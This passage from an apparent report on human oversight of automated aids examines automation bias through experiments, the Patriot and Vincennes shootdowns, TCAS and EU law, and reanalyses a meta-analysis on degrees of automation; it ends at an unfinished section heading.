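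A nurse on the first ward gets about five false alarms for every real one. If each check takes five minutes, the 590 alarms take 49 hours, and 41 of those hours go to patients without the infection. False alarms make examination less likely because they give a busy nurse good reason to put off the next check. Suppose the hospital makes the program more sensitive, so that it flags 99 per cent of infections but also 10 per cent of healthy patients. If nurses used to check 90 per cent of alarms and now check 70 per cent, they examine about 69 infected patients instead of 86. The 70 per cent is invented, but it shows how oversight can get worse when a detector becomes more sensitive.

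Unflagged patients present the opposite problem. Only about one in 1,900 has the infection, so hardly anyone will look for the five the program missed.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with the help of an aid that announced each fault, diagnosed it and suggested a response. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21 per cent of participants in one study and 75 per cent in the other followed it, mostly without checking it properly against the other readings. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more likely to skip the checks.

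In their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues included an aid that gave only a diagnosis and left the response to the participant. Automation bias appeared with this aid as well as with the more automated ones. In a second experiment, failures of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. These experiments tested wrong diagnoses, not false alarms, but if the same holds for alarms, a few false ones could undo the trust built by many real ones.

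### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army used Patriot batteries mainly to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, killing three people.

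Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, a thousandth of the hospital program's false-alarm rate. But two of the eleven engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, called that rate of 18 per cent unacceptable.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot it down. Patriot's software recognised missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent, and the battery's crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.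 An IFF query brought no reply, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

The crew's main check was the IFF query, which could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The software had also used the lack of a reply to classify the track, so the crew's check repeated evidence that the label was already partly based on.

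The crew also lacked other sources of evidence. They had not received the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system. Hawley recounts that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but operator training never covered this.

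Accounts of the second shootdown, on 2 April, conflict. In a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command attributed it to repeated misidentification. One battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified the jet as a missile. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

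In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the launch to a misunderstanding. After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. The interceptor searched for a missile and picked up the F/A-18 instead.

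In Central Command's account, several people agreed on a label without independent evidence for it. Two similar radars watching the same aircraft can make the same mistake, so the second report should have raised confidence less than it did. In Hawley's account, the false track led to automatic action, so the case belongs partly with those of machines that act under supervision. The Tornado is the clearer example of failed perception, since the Patriot crew still had to decide whether to fire.

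The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, sharing more data between systems and giving operators more control. The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's labels, according to Hawley, but did not lengthen their training much.

Similar problems appeared in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another after its crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. As with the Tornado, nobody could tell a failed check from evidence of an enemy. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators also faulted the people involved, citing too little joint training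 and a lack of "forceful backup" among the crew.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles. They hit the airliner eight nautical miles away at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people on board, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*.

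The ship's AEGIS system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Analysts examined its tapes for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) and found a steady climb and a transponder reply in a mode that civilian aircraft use. But the crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving at them. Early official statements repeated the crew's version, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later described how far it differed from the record.

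The label "F-14" came from an operator querying the aircraft's transponder. The device accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which the operator had set to the area around Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the aircraft as it flew away. The operator received a single reply in a military code, possibly from a different aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. The aircraft kept that label even though the code never appeared again.

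The altitude error came later. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although the console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed the reports on without glancing at the readout on the console in front of him. The captain, who was busy with the gunboats, relied on that officer. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person who expects an attack rejects data that don't fit. The Department of Defense never fully reconciled the reports with the tapes.

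*The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), gives an explanation that involves the machine. The captain asked about Flight 655 by its earlier track number, 4474, but the system had since given the flight a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. He therefore received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. The ship's large screens also had no simple indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into adding one.

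The Vincennes's sensors were right, but their information was poorly conveyed to the captain. The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew had had another source of information. More data would have helped the Vincennes crew only if someone had looked at it, because the decisive information was already on their consoles.

### The judgement inside a label

Separating perception from decision assumes that a machine can report what is there without also deciding what to do about it. This is plausible when the machine reports an altitude, but less so when it calls an aircraft "hostile". The outputs below could all describe the same aircraft.

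| Output | What it settles | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing, 360 knots | Which echoes belong together | What the object is, whether it is a threat, what to do |
| "F-14" | The type of aircraft | Whether it means to attack, what to do |
| "Assumed hostile" | How to treat an object nobody has identified | Whether, when and how to respond |
| First on a list of threats | What deserves attention first | Whether to follow that order |
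| "Engage" | The response | Whether to accept it |

Only the last row is openly a recommendation, but the third and fourth come close. When the Vincennes detected Flight 655, American directives for the region required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This label recorded where an aircraft had come from and a policy about how to treat it. The general in charge of Central Command ordered a correction after the shootdown. Crowe thought the later mistake about the F-14 had made little difference, because the captain would have had to treat an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft the same way.

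The software's classification of the Tornado had a similar effect. The rules let crews fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, so classifying the jet as one also gave the crew permission to shoot. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Any label that depends on a threshold also contains a judgement about costs. Suppose a crew will fire at whatever the software labels hostile. Let *p* be the probability that an object really is hostile, *M* the deaths from ignoring a real attacker, and *F* the deaths from shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft. The label reduces expected deaths when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

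*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

In course slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a missed missile causes up to thousands of deaths and a downed friendly aircraft causes fewer than ten. With *M* at 1,000 and *F* at 10, the software should apply the label "hostile" at a probability of about 1 per cent. If the object might be an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 22 per cent, even though the radar data could be identical. An operator who sees only the label can't tell which threshold the designers chose, or that they chose one at all. A hospital makes the same kind of choice when it decides how likely an infection must be before a patient counts as "high risk".

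Defenders of the distinction between perceiving and deciding can reply that every useful description involves some judgement. Nobody can act on raw radar echoes, and if every category counted as a decision, no machine would merely perceive. A label also leaves a choice of response, since a captain told that an aircraft is hostile can still warn it, track it, turn away or fire. The captain of the Vincennes had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, partly because it was not emitting the electronic signals he expected from an attacker.

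The frigate USS Sides provides better evidence for this view. Its commander, David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. Cox recounts that Carlson had his crew issue radio warnings and then point the ship's missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter should have reacted, but this aircraft did not. Carlson's own radar showed it climbing gradually, and he concluded that it was an airliner.

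Carlson's ship was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not fighting gunboats, so the two ships do not make a controlled comparison. But they suggest that people can still decide how to respond to a label when they have time, separate evidence and no standing rule that ties the label to one response. When those conditions are missing, the label "hostile" works much like an instruction to engage, even if the designers built the software only to inform. Carlson had rejected the label but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that the ship with the better radar had more accurate information.

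## When the machine recommends and the human decides

A doctor who receives a recommended drug and dose has to judge whether that treatment is good enough, rather than think of possible treatments. The doctor now starts with an answer and then looks at the evidence for it, instead of working from the evidence to an answer.

### From finding an answer to judging one

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, call this backward reasoning. They argue that designers often automate a person's analysis when they meant only to support it, which turns the person into a passive supervisor. Their argument is conceptual and relies on other researchers' experiments. If they are right, recognition, the second factor of the catch rate, might fall even when somebody reads every recommendation.

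People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who would have chosen a dose of 4 unaided may see a recommendation of 12, settle on 9 and feel they have corrected it. A recommendation without a number can also anchor people. Someone who has just read "transfusion recommended" may look for signs of bleeding and find some, without asking what else could explain them.

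Checking also takes up the time that the recommendation was supposed to save. Suppose a program's advice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a proper check takes five minutes, and a doctor who checks recognises 70 per cent of the errors. The doctor will spend about six hours checking for each error caught. If the program improves until only 0.5 per cent of its advice is wrong, that rises to about 24 hours. It is reasonable for a busy doctor to check less at that point, but the remaining errors are then more likely to reach patients. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found a related pattern, in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

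Fear of blame can also lead doctors to follow a recommendation, since they can point to the system if its advice was wrong but have to explain alone why they overrode good advice. Some emergency physicians interviewed for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a system, especially if the hospital kept its recommendations on record. Because of this pressure, a doctor can suspect an error and still let it pass.

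It doesn't follow that people should reject more advice. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) works through a case in which an aid is right 70 per cent of the time and its user, unaided, 60 per cent. If the user accepts half the advice without being able to tell good from bad, the result is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65

which is worse than following the aid every time. Discretion helps only if the user does better than the aid on the cases where the user rejects its advice. Suppose a doctor rejects 20 of 100 recommendations and gets 12 of those 20 cases right. If the doctor picked the 20 at random, the aid was right in about 14 of them, and the doctor's discretion has cost two correct answers. If the doctor has some skill at spotting bad advice, and the aid was right in only eight of the 20, discretion has gained four.

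### Experiments that compare information with advice

Crocoll and Coury (1990) made an early direct comparison of status information and recommendations, in a task where people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group got an aircraft's status, such as its identity, a second got a recommendation, a third got both, and a fourth worked unaided. All three kinds of aid helped when they were accurate. When the aid was wrong, the people who saw only status suffered least. They still had to decide whether to engage, which perhaps gave them a reason to look at the aircraft again.

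In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the comparison in a flight simulator with 27 pilots. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, 16 of them with ice, and the displays were right 70 per cent of the time. Accurate displays improved pilots' performance, but inaccurate ones made it worse than having no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

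One set of results gives an idea of the size of the effect. Pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. These figures don't separate the two displays, but they allow a rough calculation. If *r* is the share of the time that an aid is right, the expected stall rate is

0.18*r* + 0.89(1 − *r*)

This falls below the unaided 30 per cent only when *r* is above about 83 per cent. At the 70 per cent the pilots had, it is about 39 per cent, so on this measure they would have been safer with no aid. The break-even point would be higher if pilots trusted a better aid more and checked it less.

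Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested how reliability changes the comparison. Eighteen participants in a simulated command post chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. An information aid listed the possible pairings with the relevant distances. Of three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one offered a few of the best and one named a single choice. Reliable aids made people faster. When aids were right 80 per cent of the time, mistakes by decision aids reduced accuracy more than mistakes by the information aid. When aids were right only 60 per cent of the time, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds. The advantage of information over advice therefore appeared with the more reliable aids, which people had more reason to trust. Many current systems are right far more than 80 per cent of the time, but a study of 18 people is weak evidence of what would happen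 with them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had eighty students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half also had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges were perfectly reliable but the computer was not. On six occasions, the computer failed to announce an event. Students with the computer responded to 59 per cent of those events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. On six other occasions, the computer made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

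The unaided students scored 97 per cent, so the events were not simply hard to see. As on the Vincennes, people had the correct information in front of them and did not use it. But the same computer both warned and advised, so we can't tell from the experiment whether advice does more damage than a missing alarm.

The other three experiments point to greater harm when advice is wrong, and pooled analyses of many such studies test how general that is. There are reasons for caution about the individual results. Sarter and Schroeder's command display showed pilots what to do instead of where the ice was, so a pilot who doubted the command had little on the display to check it against. And Manzey and colleagues found automation bias even with an aid that gave only a diagnosis.

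### A trial in which advice did no worse

Mastrianni and colleagues tested advice given in addition to information. They asked 35 clinicians to decide whether the child in each of 12 simulated injury cases needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. A recorded voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

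Three of the cases had no AI support. Three had a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. The other six had the same display, which also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two treatments once the recording ended. The researchers scripted the AI's output so that three of the 12 recommendations each clinician saw were wrong. They excluded the answers of one clinician who had technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

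| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the first arrangement gave better odds of a correct decision. Only the first comparison is statistically significant. The second row doesn't prove that information alone is useless, because each clinician saw information alone in only three cases and the estimate is imprecise. The third row compares advice with information directly, and its interval includes 1, so it doesn't establish that advice was better.

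Wrong recommendations rarely misled clinicians. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, the clinician had already moved on before it appeared. In the other 71, clinicians gave 34 wrong answers, but they had chosen 26 of those before seeing the advice. Of the remaining eight, two were switches from the right answer and six came from clinicians who had not yet answered. Clinicians far more often failed to act on correct recommendations. In 51 cases they had chosen a wrong answer, saw a correct recommendation and still submitted a wrong answer. They switched from wrong to right after a correct recommendation only 15 times.

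Timing probably explains much of the difference between the clinicians and the pilots. Most of the clinicians had already formed their own answer when the advice arrived, and the findings were still on the screen. They were also treating a kind of emergency they had trained for, whereas the command display did the most damage in unfamiliar icing. In the debriefing, one emergency physician said even wrong advice was useful because it "forces me to stop and think". Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations altogether.

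The two displays worked the same way until the recording ended, yet the answers clinicians settled on before then were right 64 per cent of the time in cases that later showed recommendations and 55 per cent of the time in cases with information alone. Part of this gap arises because an early mistake that a clinician corrected after seeing the advice no longer counts as an early answer. Chance may also explain some of it, in which case the recommendations helped less than the odds ratio of 1.80 suggests.

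### Asking for the human's answer first

If an early answer protects people, designers could require one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing" designs, including one that withheld the AI's advice until the person had made a decision. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately, but people liked them less. Mastrianni and colleagues note a more serious drawback in their review of earlier work: answering first can make people less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. The 51 uncorrected mistakes in their own trial may be an example.

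Kahn and colleagues used the answer-first procedure with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Compared with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated trust in the algorithm. Both groups answered first, so the comparison is better evidence about the people than about the procedure. Military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets also answered a survey for a small amount of course credit, under far less pressure than a Patriot crew with one minute to decide.

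Holmberg and colleagues doubt that asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's is enough. The person and the machine still analyse the case separately, and the person still has to make sense of the machine's output afterwards, when they may be anchored on their own answer. Asking first also takes time. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people under time pressure were faster when the advice came first, and about as accurate.

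Remedies in general have a mixed record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people could tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The interventions, such as explanations of the AI's reasoning, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results may not apply well to doctors and pilots.

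### Giving evidence without a verdict

Another remedy is to show people the evidence instead of a recommendation, or at least alongside it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers assess an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. The workers named the documents as the most useful thing on the screen whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak.

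In early sessions of that experiment, people who were asked whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked them instead whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute time limit. The new question changed the task from finding an answer to judging one. Convenience may also matter. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to see the sources, and did so only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

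Experts do more with AI information than accept or reject it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, gave 25 physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to think aloud. The physicians saw eight kinds of information, including the unusual features of a case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. Some kinds led them to resolve a contradiction and others to consider an alternative. The study examined how physicians reason and did not measure how often they catch the AI's errors.

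In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 pilots to choose an airport for an emergency diversion. The pilots worked in four groups of eight, each with a different kind of support. In one scenario the AI favoured Casablanca and all but one pilot chose it, but so did almost everyone in the group without AI. Agreement with an AI is therefore poor evidence of dependence on it. In another scenario the AI recommended Hanover, which the researchers had set up as the airport to avoid. Fourteen pilots chose it, with between one and six in each group. The groups were so small that a couple of pilots choosing differently could change which kind of support ranked best.

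### TCAS and the duty to follow the machine

In some emergencies, stopping to judge the advice is more dangerous than following it. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two jets ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will be at their closest in 40 seconds.

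TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, usually 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. This shows the pilots where the other aircraft is, but they are not supposed to manoeuvre in response. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The traffic advisory belongs to information analysis and the resolution advisory to decision selection. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

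Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was alone and covering two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, advisories from the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, directed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller could not see these advisories and repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

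The Tupolev's crew weighed a machine's output against another source, as human overseers are normally expected to do, but that source was a controller who knew less than the machine. German investigators named the controller's late instruction and the crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. They also faulted the rules on TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. Conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS had also nearly caused a collision over Japan the year before.

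In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The case for obedience is unusually strong here, for reasons that mostly don't apply to a program that recommends drugs. TCAS deals with one narrow problem, engineers have tested its logic on very large numbers of simulated encounters, and a pilot can rarely gather better information in 20 seconds. Each crew's safety also depends on what the other crew does, so a pilot who departs from the advisory for a good reason may still fly into an aircraft whose crew followed theirs.

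Pilots did not comply reliably even when they had a clear duty to do so. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, examined recorded encounters around Boston and found that only 13 per cent of pilots' responses were as prompt and vigorous as TCAS assumes. In 24 per cent of cases the aircraft moved in the direction opposite to the one advised, perhaps sometimes because the pilots could see the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. Airbus has since automated the manoeuvre on many of its aircraft, beginning with the A380 in 2009. The autopilot flies the resolution advisory, so the system now decides rather than recommends, while the crew supervise and can disconnect it.

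### When the law treats advice as a decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly significant. It allows some exceptions, with safeguards. A company could try to avoid this rule by having software produce a score and a person decide. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took roughly that position after a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, arguing that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

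The EU's Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's reading of the law could leave applicants without an explanation. The agency would not owe one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

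This test looks at what people do with the advice, which the autonomy scales mostly ignore, but it doesn't specify how strong the reliance has to be. A bank that follows 99 per cent of scores might be deferring to them, or it might have checked each one and found it sound. The Casablanca diversion shows why the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. Human review doesn't guarantee protection either. HIIG's *AI under supervision* (2024), from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An AI system flagged possible fraud and, despite human oversight, the authorities wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to repay money.

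Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or override the output. Under the same article, overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka and colleagues' study showed this bias even though they knew that their computer could be wrong.

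Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk because of their field of use, such as employment, education or public benefits. A system qualifies if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The article lists the kinds of work that can meet this condition:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
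- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption, so a credit score like SCHUFA's would not qualify. The Act originally applied the high-risk duties in these fields from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

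The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks depends on a machine being able to prepare a decision without influencing it. That is plausible for software that translates or indexes the documents in a benefits claim, but less so for software that selects which documents a caseworker should read, because the caseworker cannot object to the omission of a page they never saw. Under Article 6(4), the company that sells the software makes the first assessment of how much it influences decisions, and must document that assessment.

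## Tests of a boundary between analysis and choice

The experiments with icing displays and command posts suggest that wrong advice does more harm than wrong information, but they were small. The broader claim, that human control deteriorates sharply when a machine starts choosing actions, comes mainly from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on people working with different degrees of automation.

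The meta-analysis tested the "lumberjack effect", the prediction that more automation makes the person and the machine perform better together while the machine works, but worse once it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), a later defence of the idea by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises it as "The higher the trees are, the harder they fall". Three of its four authors had also worked on the meta-analysis.

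### Combining 18 experiments

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The analysts ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, and treated two conditions as tied if their difference was not statistically significant. They used ranks because few of the original papers reported the size of their effects.

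For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It works by comparing every possible pair of conditions. The standard version for rankings with ties is

τ = (C − D) / √((N − A)(N − P))

where *N* is the number of pairs, *C* the number in which the more automated condition did better, and *D* the number in which it did worse. *A* and *P* are the numbers of pairs tied on automation and on performance. Tau runs from −1, when more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, when it always goes with better performance.

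Suppose people in an experiment do equally well with two aids but worse with a third, which is the most automated. One of the three pairs is a tie, and in the other two people do worse with the more automated aid, so τ = −2 / √(3 × 2), or about −.82. If an experiment has only two conditions, τ is −1 whenever people do significantly worse in the more automated one, however small the difference.

The analysts then averaged tau across experiments. They looked separately at six experiments in which the system only gave people information in some conditions and also selected an action in others.

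| Measure | Average tau, all experiments that measured it | Average tau, experiments that crossed from analysis to action selection |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | +.51 | +.68 |
| Return-to-manual performance, after it breaks down | −.34 | −.90 |
| Situation awareness | −.29 | Not reported |

All three averages for the full set differed significantly from zero, although the one for situation awareness only just did. The −.90 attracted more attention. The analysts concluded that there was a "critical boundary" between analysing information and selecting an action. They suggested that choosing actions themselves helps people stay aware of the situation, much as people remember words better when they have produced them. They advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that people can take over after a failure.

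### What the −.90 rests on

Six experiments crossed the boundary, but only two of them contributed to the −.90. The meta-analysis tabulates correlations for 18 experiments, but only nine have a value for return-to-manual performance. Those nine values reproduce both the published average and its test statistic. Two of the nine are from the boundary group, and their correlations of −.816 and −1 average −.91. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, two critics of the lumberjack effect, reprints the rows for two of the other boundary experiments, with the return-to-manual column blank in both.

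The other seven experiments have an average correlation of −.17, so the gap between the two groups is large. But one of the seven, a study of a planning task, has a correlation of −.837, almost the same as in the two boundary experiments. With so few studies, something other than the boundary could easily explain the gap.

The two boundary experiments came from the same Berlin laboratory and used the same simulator. In the first, Manzey and colleagues had students supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, the students had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the system stable by hand for the minute that the repair took. One group of 14 had no help. Three other groups of 14 worked without help for 40 minutes, with an aid for two hours, and then without it for another 40 minutes. One group's aid only diagnosed the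 fault, another's also listed the necessary actions, and the third's carried out those actions once the student confirmed.

Manzey and colleagues compared the first and last 40 minutes on three measures. The share of correct diagnoses did not change significantly, and participants identified faults faster. The only loss was in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range. On that measure, the two groups whose aids diagnosed or recommended improved considerably with practice, while the group whose aid also acted got slightly worse. The researchers called these signs of loss weak.

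Two equal groups and a worse third one give a tau of −.816, as in the example above. The correlation therefore reflects a difference between recommending and acting. The experiment showed no loss between diagnosing and recommending, where the boundary is supposed to be. A simple explanation for the result is that the third aid had stabilised the oxygen itself for two hours, so its users missed the practice that the others got.

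The second experiment, from 2011, had 32 students and only two aids, one that diagnosed and one that also acted after confirmation. Neither aid only recommended, so the effect of choosing an action could not be separated from the effect of carrying it out. The reported loss came from a session between 4 and 8 a.m., when participants had been awake for more than 20 hours. Those who had used the more automated aid then had much more trouble working by hand than they had during the day.

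### Taking over is not the same as catching an error

In the final 40 minutes of both experiments, everyone knew that the aid was gone. Return-to-manual performance therefore shows how well people do a job after a handover, which bears on successful intervention, the last factor in the catch rate. It is weak evidence of whether they would have noticed that the machine was wrong.

Manzey and colleagues tested that separately, with one wrong diagnosis at the end of the two hours. Six of the 14 participants with the diagnosis aid followed it, as did seven of the 14 with the recommendation aid and five of the 14 with the aid that acted. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Participants with an aid therefore made far more errors on this fault than those without one, but the kind of aid made no significant difference. The groups were too small to show whether the kind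 of aid matters. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of adding a recommendation runs from 30 percentage points fewer errors to 44 points more.

Most of those errors were failures to recognize what the readings showed. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the people who caught the error slowed down.

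In the 2011 experiment, sleep deprivation made it harder for people to return to manual work after using the more automated aid, but it seems to have made them better at catching the aid's mistakes. One of 16 sleep-deprived participants followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with seven of 16 tested during the day. The tired participants checked the aid's output more thoroughly, perhaps because they did not trust themselves.

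The meta-analysis leaves out much of the evidence on catching errors. Its boundary group includes the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues, but its table uses them mainly as data on performance while the automation worked. Neither the return-to-manual average nor the situation awareness average includes their findings on wrong advice. Those findings are better evidence for a boundary than the −.90, even though they come from small groups.

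Three of the six boundary experiments also measured situation awareness, with correlations of 0, 0 and −.707. Their average of −.24 is slightly weaker than the −.29 for all the experiments, so the supposed boundary does not appear in situation awareness.

### Nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator

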